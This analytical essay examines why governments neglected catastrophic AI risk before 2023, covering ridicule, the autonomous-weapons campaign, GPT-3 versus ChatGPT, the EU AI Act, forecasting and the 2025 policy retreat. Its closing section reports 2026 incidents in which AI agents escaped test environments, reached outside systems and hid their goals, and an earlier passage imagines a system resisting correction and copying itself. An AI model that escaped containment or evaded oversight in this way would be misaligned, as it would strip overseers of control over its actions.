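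Marks has a stronger point about large comets, which astronomers might not spot until they were as close as Jupiter, perhaps less than a year from impact. He says only nuclear explosives could stop one, and nobody has any ready. No cheap survey can show in advance whether a large comet will hit Earth, and governments have done little about the threat. Catastrophic AI risk was more like the threat from comets than the threat from asteroids in that respect.

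### The campaign against killer robots

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. By 2007, journalists were comparing them to the Terminator. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, studied how the subject reached the UN despite these comparisons. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. She gave a shorter account in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014).

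Carpenter found that fear of ridicule hindered efforts to restrict autonomous weapons before diplomats had to decide anything. When the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers, asked established disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused because of the hype, worried that people would see the subject as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood-style fears. By Carpenter's count, six years passed between the scientists' first warnings and the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013.

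This is good evidence that fear of ridicule can delay a warning about AI. Carpenter was defending the campaign against a charge of scaremongering, so she had some reason to stress how sober it was. But the early refusals do not make the organisations look good, and she had spoken to the people involved. If the organisations hesitated over weapons that armies were already moving towards, they would presumably have been even warier of superintelligence.

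After deciding to go ahead, the campaigners adopted the insult as their name. One veteran, Marc Garlasco, explained that science fiction would be "the elephant in the room" if they never mentioned it, so it was better to get it out of the way. In their first press release, they said they were not talking about the Terminator, and their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. With governments, they dropped the jokes and discussed questions about the laws of war, such as whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian.

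By May 2014, when delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva, ridicule no longer kept the subject off the intergovernmental agenda, though some speakers still used it. Carpenter, who attended, noticed that no campaigner mentioned Robocop or the Terminator on the floor. The speakers who did were defending the weapons and wanted to dismiss the campaign's case as hype. One expert began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view.

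The public may have been less inclined to laugh at worries about autonomous weapons than campaigners feared. In a 2013 survey by the University of Massachusetts, half the respondents answered questions about films, including *The Terminator*, before giving their opinion of the weapons. Their opinions did not differ significantly from those of the other half. Most of those who opposed the weapons gave moral reasons, such as the need for someone to be accountable for mistakes.

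People who warned of superintelligence could not easily copy this approach. The campaigners could change the subject from films to drones and existing law, but nobody had built even a crude superintelligence to discuss. Bode and Huelss think the comparison with films did harm even in the weapons debate, because it made autonomy look like a future problem when armies were already adding it to their weapons bit by bit. Catastrophic AI risk, however, was mostly a future problem.

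The Geneva talks have not produced a treaty. By April 2019 most participating states had proposed negotiating one, but Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected the idea, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* (2019). In November 2026 the weapons convention's member states met to decide whether to start formal negotiations, and the campaign counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules.

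Under the consensus rule, that was not enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) confirms the result. Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding.

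Opponents now relied on policy arguments rather than ridicule. Russia argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. By overcoming ridicule, the campaigners won more than ten years of official discussion, but no treaty. Similar discussion of catastrophic AI risk would have put it on the intergovernmental agenda before 2023.

### The thin evidence for ridicule in AI diplomacy

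The best evidence of fear of ridicule would be a memoir or interview in which a negotiator recalled dropping a sentence about loss of control because colleagues would have laughed. Published accounts of how the OECD, UNESCO and the EU's expert group drafted their texts seem to contain no such recollection. The two academics who reportedly threatened to leave the EU group may have feared embarrassment, but nobody recorded their motive.

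Most of the surviving evidence, such as CSER's remark about the "robot apocalypse", concerns researchers and advocates. Officials who consulted them could easily have come to see the subject as slightly embarrassing, but none of this evidence shows that a worried official kept quiet.

Some officials did speak about the risk, among them Obama and Irakli Beridze of UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute. Neither seems to have suffered for it, and Beridze went on to head the institute's AI centre. But they may not have been typical, because a president can withstand ridicule more easily than a junior diplomat can, and Beridze worked on AI professionally.

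A lack of jokes about AI risk in parliamentary records would be weak evidence of what legislators thought of it. Duncan mocked the search for aliens because there was a budget to cut and publicity to gain. No government was spending $12.3 million a year on preventing an AI takeover, so a legislator had little to gain by mocking the idea.

The asteroid case is a better comparison. Advocates and officials complained in print about the "giggle factor" in 1994, 2000 and 2003, while they were still trying to overcome it. They knew about the ridicule because they kept making requests. If many officials had tried to raise catastrophic AI risk before 2023 and been ridiculed, some of them would probably have complained too. The shortage of such complaints suggests that few tried, which fits the marginality explanation at least as well as the ridicule explanation.

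A strong enough fear of ridicule would produce the same shortage, though, because people who expect to be laughed at don't ask. They also rarely leave a record of their fear. Minutes don't include remarks that a delegate decided not to make, and a delegate who is afraid of looking foolish is unlikely to admit it in an email to the people whose opinion matters.

Government archives may eventually provide better evidence. For example, an official might have suggested a line about loss of control in an internal draft, and a superior might have written "too science fiction" in the margin. Britain normally opens its files after about 20 years, so its papers on the 2019 AI principles should start to appear around 2040.

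## Why GPT-3 did not move governments and ChatGPT did

Officials may also have ignored catastrophic AI risk because AI did not look powerful until late 2022. If so, governments should have reacted to the first advance that was striking enough. In 2020, the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a program that writes text. Many specialists found it very striking, but governments hardly responded. They did respond to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

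GPT-3 and ChatGPT are both language models, programs that learn from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT ran on a refined descendant of GPT-3, so a new kind of technology can't explain why only ChatGPT moved governments.

### The two releases compared

| | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Paper in May 2020, first outside users in June 2020 | 30 November 2022 |
| Who could use it | Approved applicants until 18 November 2021, then any developer in a supported country | Anyone in a supported country who signed up |
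| Price | Free for the first two months, then paid | Free |
| Where people met it | Mostly inside other companies' products | On a chat page |
| Use | Tens of thousands of developers and over 300 apps by March 2021 | An estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 |
| Timing | First months of the COVID-19 pandemic | After most countries had lifted their restrictions |

OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which lets developers build a model into their own software. It admitted only approved customers with approved uses because it feared misuse (OpenAI, 2020). It was especially wary of open-ended products that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject, as ChatGPT later did. These precautions probably helped keep ministers from noticing GPT-3.

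Many people still came across GPT-3's writing. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), it was producing 4.5 billion words a day by March 2021, enough to fill about 45,000 novels. But people met it in a summary of customer complaints or a tool for searching news archives, usually under another company's name, so a minister could have used GPT-3 without knowing it.

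ChatGPT was also easier to talk to. The first version of GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so someone who typed "What is the capital of France?" might get the answer or four more quiz questions, whereas ChatGPT would answer. But much of this improvement was available a year earlier. When OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, it was already offering the Instruct series, versions trained to follow instructions (OpenAI, 2021).

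GPT-3 was well publicized. OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse, and The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) shows that this had brought it publicity. In September 2020 *The Guardian* printed an essay, assembled by editors from eight GPT-3 attempts, on why people had nothing to fear from AI. ChatGPT got far more coverage, but much of it was about how many people were using the product, so it was partly a result of public access.

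The pandemic is a weaker explanation for why officials who worked on AI overlooked GPT-3 than for why health ministers did. Governments still founded the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020, the month GPT-3 got its first outside users, and UNESCO's experts drafted their recommendation on AI ethics online. Governments then had another year to notice GPT-3 between the end of its waiting list and the release of ChatGPT.

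### What GPT-3 showed specialists

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which made it over 100 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes seven smaller versions that OpenAI also trained, the smallest with 125 million parameters. The versions differed mainly in size, so researchers could see how size affected performance. Average accuracy across 42 tests rose steadily with size, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 thought it remarkable that the new abilities came "merely from scaling", and that several expected much larger models to be better still.

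Suppose a company trains a series of language models, starting small and using ten times as much computing power each time, and increases the model size and the amount of training text to match. At each step, the model's error in predicting text falls by about the same proportion. The results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the company can extend that line to estimate how much better a $100 million model would be before building it.

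Such regularities are called scaling laws. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) pointed out that scaling laws make large models a safer investment, so companies would keep building them. But it also showed that nobody could predict particular abilities in the same way. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model got 80%. The paper compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a whole season.

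These results mattered for catastrophic risk because many people who thought powerful AI was far off assumed that it would need new ideas. If much of the progress could come from making models larger, spending more money could make powerful AI arrive sooner. And if abilities could appear without warning, a dangerous one might too, as Ganguli and colleagues said.

An official who tried GPT-3 would not have seen the alarming trend, because using a single model could not show how much models improved as they grew. If she had asked it to add pairs of three-digit numbers, such as 348 and 571, it would have got one in five wrong, and she would reasonably have concluded that it was worse than a pocket calculator. A specialist would have compared that result with a model a thirteenth of the size, which got more than nine in ten wrong.

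Officials could have learned about the trend by asking. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (Ganguli et al., February 2022) was written partly for policymakers. But it was a 26-page technical paper, and before ChatGPT officials had little reason to read it because few voters or ministers were asking about language models.

### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a good test because officials worked on the same rules before and after ChatGPT. Although it is a law rather than a diplomatic statement, the governments of 27 countries negotiated over it in the Council of the European Union.

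The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) was meant to address the "risks of specific uses of AI" and sorted those uses into four levels of risk. A program that screens job applicants would face strict rules, for example, and a spam filter almost none. The proposal had no specific provisions on general-purpose AI, as Madiega (2023) notes in *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

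Rules that classify a system by its purpose are hard to apply to a model that can do almost anything. Ganguli and colleagues describe a fantasy game built on GPT-3 whose players found that the right prompts could get it to discuss any topic. A regulator who judged the game by its purpose would have classed it as entertainment.

Governments first responded to general-purpose AI systems by proposing to exempt them from the EU's AI Act. Slovenia, then chairing the Council of the European Union, circulated a draft on 29 November 2021, eleven days after OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3. Under that draft, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), selling or using a general-purpose system "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. The drafters' examples of such systems included speech recognition, translation and question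 answering, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). They seem to have had in mind components that other companies would build into products.

The next chair, France, reversed this in May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that the French deleted the exemption and proposed duties for general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. This was more than six months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT did not prompt the reversal. Academics and campaigners had been pressing for the change. Madiega names the Future of Life Institute among the organisations that wanted general-purpose AI covered.

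Companies lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper arguing that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), which quotes a *TIME* investigation. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. BusinessEurope, an employers' lobby, complained that broad rules on general-purpose AI went against the Act's whole approach.

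The member states' compromise, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), is dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. It would apply some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, but left the details to a later measure, after a consultation and an impact assessment. Governments had agreed unanimously to send this text to a meeting of ministers on 6 December, six days after the release.

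Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told Table.Media in May 2023 that in autumn 2022 the Council had thought it too early to regulate such models. "I think the reality has changed since the fall," he said (*AI rapporteur*, 2023).

The Parliament was less willing to wait. Its committees proposed direct duties for companies that make foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks (Inside Privacy, *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*). The full Parliament approved its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Mondaq, *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act*).

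For systems like ChatGPT, the Parliament's text added requirements for transparency, safeguards against illegal content and a public summary of the copyrighted material used in training, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). These are sensible duties for a popular product, but a company could meet all three with a model it could not control. The Parliament also did not treat foundation models as high-risk by default, according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023).

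*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators. Drafts of the Act show that officials already knew such systems existed and had argued over them for a year, but they had not expected a hundred million people to start using one over the winter.

### Forecasts made in advance

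Forecasts written before an advance are better evidence of whether people expected it than claims made afterward, and there are two good sets from 2021 and 2022.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's best scores on several standard tests. One test, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests, and the best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, which they had not expected until about 2025. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, admits that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

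The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons or "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events of all kinds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what later happened.

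| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of school and professional exams | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters much more so. One burst of progress in language models could have produced all four results, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias than four independent mistakes would be. But the forecasters overestimated how fast green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air would advance, so they were not simply slow to believe in new technology.

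Participants who were more accurate on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks, so the scores don't support the fear of extinction either. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters did about equally well.

Google's Minerva model reached 50% on the MATH benchmark at the end of June 2022. The result shocked forecasters, but the public couldn't use Minerva and governments did not react. Even some of the superforecasters in the forecasting tournament may have missed it. In the first round, the superforecasters were 95% confident that the best score would still be below 55% in 2024, although it had just reached 50%.

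People who did notice adjusted quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and both results fell well within the range he expected. By then GPT-4, the much stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023, held the record on MMLU. A forecaster who commented on his article had declined to forecast the MMLU result in 2022 because they already knew GPT-4's score, many months before the public did.

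Forecasters were surprised by a test result in the summer of 2022, and officials by a product the following winter, when the better forecasters already expected models of about that strength. Capability surprise therefore explains the timing of governments' reaction poorly if it means that experts were surprised, but much better if it means that ministers, journalists and voters could try the technology themselves. The second definition relies on hindsight, though, because an analyst in 2020 might well have thought an essay in a national newspaper visible enough to make governments react.

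### Four causes that arrived together

Between November 2022 and May 2023, governments saw the release of ChatGPT, which was free to the public and ran on a better model than GPT-3, followed by GPT-4 and a series of warnings from scientists. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. At the end of the month, he, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

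Nobody can rerun those months with one cause missing. But for most of the causes there is a real case that comes close.

**Without a better model**, OpenAI's free chat page in 2022 would have run on the original GPT-3. It would surely have attracted many people, but many of them would have left when it answered a question with more questions. The fantasy game had given the public indirect access to GPT-3, and no government paid it much attention. However, players had to know the right prompts, so the game was a poor substitute for a chat page, and this is the least certain of the four cases.

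Without public access to ChatGPT, governments would probably have done very little. The evidence for this is better because they had a long time to react to models that only developers or researchers could use. They knew of GPT-3 through lobbyists but did not treat it as urgent, and they took no interest in Minerva. If OpenAI had sold ChatGPT's model only through its API, the Council might well have kept its plan to settle the details later.

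Without GPT-4, officials would still have had to deal with ChatGPT, which already had 100 million users. But the scientists' case would have been weaker. The open letter used GPT-4 as its threshold, and a second big release within four months made it harder to treat the first as a fluke. Hinton said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had also seen Google's own models, so he might have spoken out anyway.

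Without the warnings, governments would probably have treated chatbots as a problem of misinformation, copyright and jobs. Madiega's briefing of 31 March 2023 shows what this would have looked like. It covers bias, false information, privacy, copyright, schools and the labour market. It mentions the call for a six-month pause in one sentence, but not the fear of losing control that was a main reason for the call. The duties the Parliament proposed for systems like ChatGPT have a similar emphasis.

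Public access and the warnings therefore seem to have mattered most, and neither was enough alone. Hawking, Russell and Bostrom had given much the same warning in 2014 and 2015, when officials had no machine that could hold a conversation with them. The causes also overlapped, because the models helped change scientists' minds. Bengio had suspected in the mid-2010s that complexity might stall progress in AI, and he might have gone on thinking so if the models had been worse.

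### From chatbots to extinction

ChatGPT sometimes invented court cases, but it did not obviously threaten human survival, and most officials did not at first treat it as that kind of threat. When G7 leaders met in Hiroshima on 20 May 2023, they ordered ministerial talks on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The topics they suggested included copyright, transparency and disinformation, but not loss of control. That omission may partly reflect timing, since Hinton had spoken out less than three weeks earlier and diplomats draft much of a G7 statement well in advance.

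Four days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They said in a joint statement that they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". In June Sunak announced the summit that led to the Bletchley Declaration.

Officials could make this leap partly because ChatGPT had made general AI seem ordinary. In 2019 the EU's ethics experts had moved AGI to a footnote, where they wrote that many people found it unrealistic. In March 2023 Madiega described ChatGPT and similar products as part of "a new wave of AGI technologies". Few researchers would have agreed, since ChatGPT still failed at many tasks that people find easy. But a minister who had watched it write a speech, a poem and a piece of software no longer had to imagine a machine that could do many different things.

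The White House's 2016 forecast that general AI was decades away had also lost some of its authority. After ChatGPT, an adviser who repeated it had to explain why it was more reliable than other predictions about AI. Doubt about the date was not evidence that general AI would be dangerous, but it weakened the case for putting off Bostrom's argument, which had always been easier than refuting it.

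The people giving the warnings had also changed. Sceptics could say that Hawking, a physicist, was outside his field, but not that Hinton or Bengio were, since both were AI researchers. Company leaders' warnings carried a different kind of weight because they were about their own products, though some critics suspected a marketing trick or an attempt to steer attention away from present harms.

OpenAI's conduct gives the critics some support. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that the company had worked to weaken the AI Act while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to withdraw the licence. Whatever his motives, a legislator could turn this proposal into a bill, and Bostrom had offered no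 such proposal in 2015.

Loss of control seems to have reached European law late, in language taken from the Bletchley summit. European lawmakers had been arguing about ChatGPT for a year when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI on 8 December 2023, according to Gstrein and colleagues. The introductory part of the final Act lists "unintended issues of control" among the risks from the most capable models and credits the concern to "international approaches". Diplomats had used the same four words in the Bletchley Declaration five weeks before the EU agreement.

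## Economic competition, rivalry between states and narrow mandates

ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 led governments to include catastrophic AI risk in the Bletchley Declaration. Fifteen months later, at the third summit in the series, held in Paris, they left most of it out again. By then AI was much more capable, and governments had received a scientific report on its dangers that they had commissioned themselves. They had also already acknowledged the risk in writing, so they could hardly have been unaware of it.

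Perhaps governments had the same reasons before 2023 as in 2025. They wanted growth and advantage from AI, and no forum had the job of preventing a civilian catastrophe.

### What each forum was for

If a shipping company's AI system started to resist correction, copied itself to computers in six countries and closed a dozen ports, officials in each forum would see a different problem.

| Forum | Its business | What its officials would probably ask |
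|---|---|---|
| OECD | Economic policy | How much trade did the closures cost, and would new rules deter investment? |
| UNESCO | Education, science and culture | Do people still make the important decisions, and what does the system do to human dignity? |
| Council of Europe | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Whose rights did the company violate, and can a court give them a remedy? |
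| Geneva talks | Weapons used in armed conflict | Is the system a weapon? If not, it is someone else's subject |

These are reasonable questions, but none is about how to stop the next system. An official who raised that could expect to hear that it belonged in another forum. Narrow mandates, unlike the ethics frame, also explain why the diplomats and military experts in Geneva had no more to say about civilian loss of control than the ethicists at UNESCO.

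Mandates are more flexible than they appear, though. In 2003 the OECD co-sponsored a meeting on asteroids that might kill a billion people, a subject no closer to economic policy than runaway AI. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* describes the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023. The Council deals with threats to peace, and it did not need an amendment to the UN Charter to hold the meeting. When France wanted the Council to discuss the most advanced models in September 2026, it argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to get. A government that wants to raise a subject can usually find a similar argument to connect it to a body's mandate.

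The G7 and the G20 have no founding treaty to limit them, and the host country largely chooses the topics. National leaders have even more freedom in the General Assembly's annual debate, where each can raise any topic without the others' agreement. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) cites a UN tally in which AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in 2026, but only five delegations had raised it in 2022. The 2022 figure comes from a speech, so a careful count might find a few more. Even so, narrow mandates can't explain why nearly every leader failed to mention AI in September 2022.

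### How consensus weakens a text

At the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the Geneva talks, a single member can normally block a text by objecting to it. If each government independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a sentence about loss of control, the chance that nobody objects is about 70% for the seven countries of the G7, 36% for the 20 members of the G20, and 1 in 20,000 for all 193 members of the UN.

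Governments don't decide independently. Many follow an ally, and drafters soften the wording until likely objectors can accept it. That is how all 193 UN members could support a General Assembly resolution on AI introduced by the Biden administration, as Kraus recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). A veto therefore usually leads to a weaker text. For example, the United States sought exemptions for private companies before becoming one of the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024.

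UNESCO's recommendation partly fits this pattern. It was the only one of the main texts with a sentence about AI's long-term effects, and the United States had left UNESCO before the negotiations began. But China was a member throughout, and the sentence was about human dignity, which is easier for states to accept than a warning about extinction.

The same arithmetic gives a proposal decent odds at the G7, so the need for consensus is a weak explanation for the topic's absence there. A government can also veto only text that someone has proposed, and no published account describes a state blocking a passage on catastrophic AI risk at the G7, the OECD or the G20 before 2023.

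### Plans to lead the world in AI

Governments' plans for AI in these years were mostly about getting ahead. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In February 2019 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. The US strategy documents that Schiff studied show the same priority, with innovation by far the most common theme.

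The G7 was also enthusiastic about AI and gave growth priority over risks. According to Kraus, the French president, François Mitterrand, mentioned AI in a speech in 1982, but the subject then almost disappeared from G7 documents until 2016, when the G7 backed AI research in a joint declaration. A year later, ministers wrote that AI could "bring immense benefits to our economies and societies". They also mentioned risks, and in 2019 G7 leaders listed privacy and democracy among their concerns.

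A finance minister who has just announced €1 billion for AI laboratories will not want to sign a statement that their work might kill everyone, even if she believes it, because journalists would ask why she was funding that work. If she also believes that a rival country will build the technology anyway, she has a further reason to avoid the subject, because voters who are frightened of AI may not let her keep up with that country.

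This motive is plausible, but at least one government clearly had it and mentioned the risk anyway. Britain's national AI strategy of September 2021 was a ten-year plan to make the country an AI superpower, yet in it the government also said that it took seriously the long-term risk from AGI that does not share human aims. The statement did not deter investors, and Britain hosted the Bletchley summit two years later.

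Companies also had a motive to keep catastrophic AI risk off intergovernmental agendas, and they lobbied in Brussels against binding rules, but a sentence in a G20 statement would have placed no obligations on them.

It is hard to tell from the pre-2023 record whether competition kept catastrophic AI risk off intergovernmental agendas. If it did, official attention to the risk should fall as competition rises. Before 2023 attention was already close to zero and could hardly fall further, so only later evidence could show this prediction to be wrong.

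### The retreat in 2025

For about a year after ChatGPT's release, governments paid more attention to catastrophic AI risk. G7 talks that began in 2023 led to a code of conduct for AI developers, which covered tests for biological threats and for models that might copy themselves. A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, continued the work of the Bletchley summit.

France hosted the next summit in February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had tried in 2019 to reconcile the camps worried about near-term and long-term harms, described it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. By his account, speakers from the opening address onwards told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. He also wrote that organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back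 room, and that groups wanting to present work on security threats had to hire hotels. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also relays a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on a summit statement with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. If accurate, the report is evidence of a named government keeping the subject out of a text, which is missing for the years before 2023. But it is second-hand and may overstate American power. The final statement still promised "sustainable" AI for "People and the Planet", so the organisers did not give way on the environment. They may have been happy to leave out existential risk without any pressure.

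The United States refused to sign anyway. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the statement did too little on "harder questions around national security", so at least one government wanted the statement to cover the dangers more fully.

Kraus notes that the G7 leaders' June 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety". The leaders' main worries were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out. Around the same time, the British and American AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The American institute also gained the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments.

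Kraus blames the Trump administration first, then competition with China, industry pressure and AI's growing commercial success. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model so good that shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia had record losses, and one of Trump's donors called it AI's "Sputnik moment". Attention to risk fell in the following months even as AI improved, which only one of the six explanations, state rivalry, predicted.

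This case doesn't clearly show the effect of competition with China, because the administration also had reasons largely unrelated to it. Some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing policy on race, gender and misinformation, and the White House disliked European technology rules in general.

France is a better test because its government did not change hands between parties. In May 2022 it proposed bringing general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that companies should regulate themselves. In between, the risks had become much better known, and a French company, Mistral, had raised €105 million to build such models. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder, former minister and early ally of Macron's, warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral". France changed its position about a year before Trump's re-election, so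 Trump can't have caused the change.

### Whether governments had simply stopped believing the warnings

Governments may also have retreated because they recognised that their focus on existential risk was a mistake. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, argues that existential risk had always been a distraction from real dangers. In his account, policymakers in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse "science-fiction fears" but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the vague term "AI safety" to placate the people who were worried. He sees Paris as their chance to stop pretending to take those fears seriously.

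If he is right, the retreat supports speculativeness and ridicule as explanations more than it supports rivalry. But he offers no evidence of the embarrassment and cites no policymaker who admits to it. His argument also fits Paris better than the G7. One of the dangers he considers real is that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons, which could kill millions. G7 leaders left that out of their 2025 statement as well. They had covered it in 2023, and the evidence for it had grown stronger since, so they can't have left it out because they thought it was too far-fetched.

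Some ministers also kept saying they believed the warnings. Around the time of the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". His government renamed its safety institute the same month.

Officials can therefore know about a danger and still leave it out. This weakens any argument that infers ignorance from silence alone, including for 2018 and 2019, when Trump was also president and the G7, the OECD and the G20 adopted their main texts. But it doesn't show that officials in those years chose to leave out a danger they knew about, since they may not have known about it yet. Governments may have needed to know about the danger to raise it, but knowing may not have been enough. In that case, ignorance could explain the silence in 2018 and 2019, and competition could explain the silence in 2025.

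Leaving the risk out in 2025 took some effort, because it meant departing from earlier texts and facing complaints. Max Tegmark said that the process begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined". Before 2023, by contrast, there was almost nothing to cut except the long-term section of the EU's ethics guidelines, and the reported threats over that section came from academics, not from governments worried about China.

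### After AI agents escaped from their tests

The retreat was never complete. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI with 40 independent experts, the UN's first body whose work plainly included loss of control. But India called the fourth summit, which it hosted in early 2026, the AI Impact Summit. The name suggests that the organisers did not want to return to Bletchley's emphasis, though a title is weak evidence.

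The United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This was two months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, so that incident did not prompt the talks.

Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had reached outside systems during tests. Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model targeted a UN trade agency's statistics site more than 16,000 times between April and June, without doing any damage.

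The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), about the Hugging Face breach. The panel blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but was more concerned about training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the UN's central purpose. If so, narrow mandates would be much less of an obstacle.

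Governments then split over what to do. The President of the Republic of Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cited AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards". Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States and China were not among them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026).

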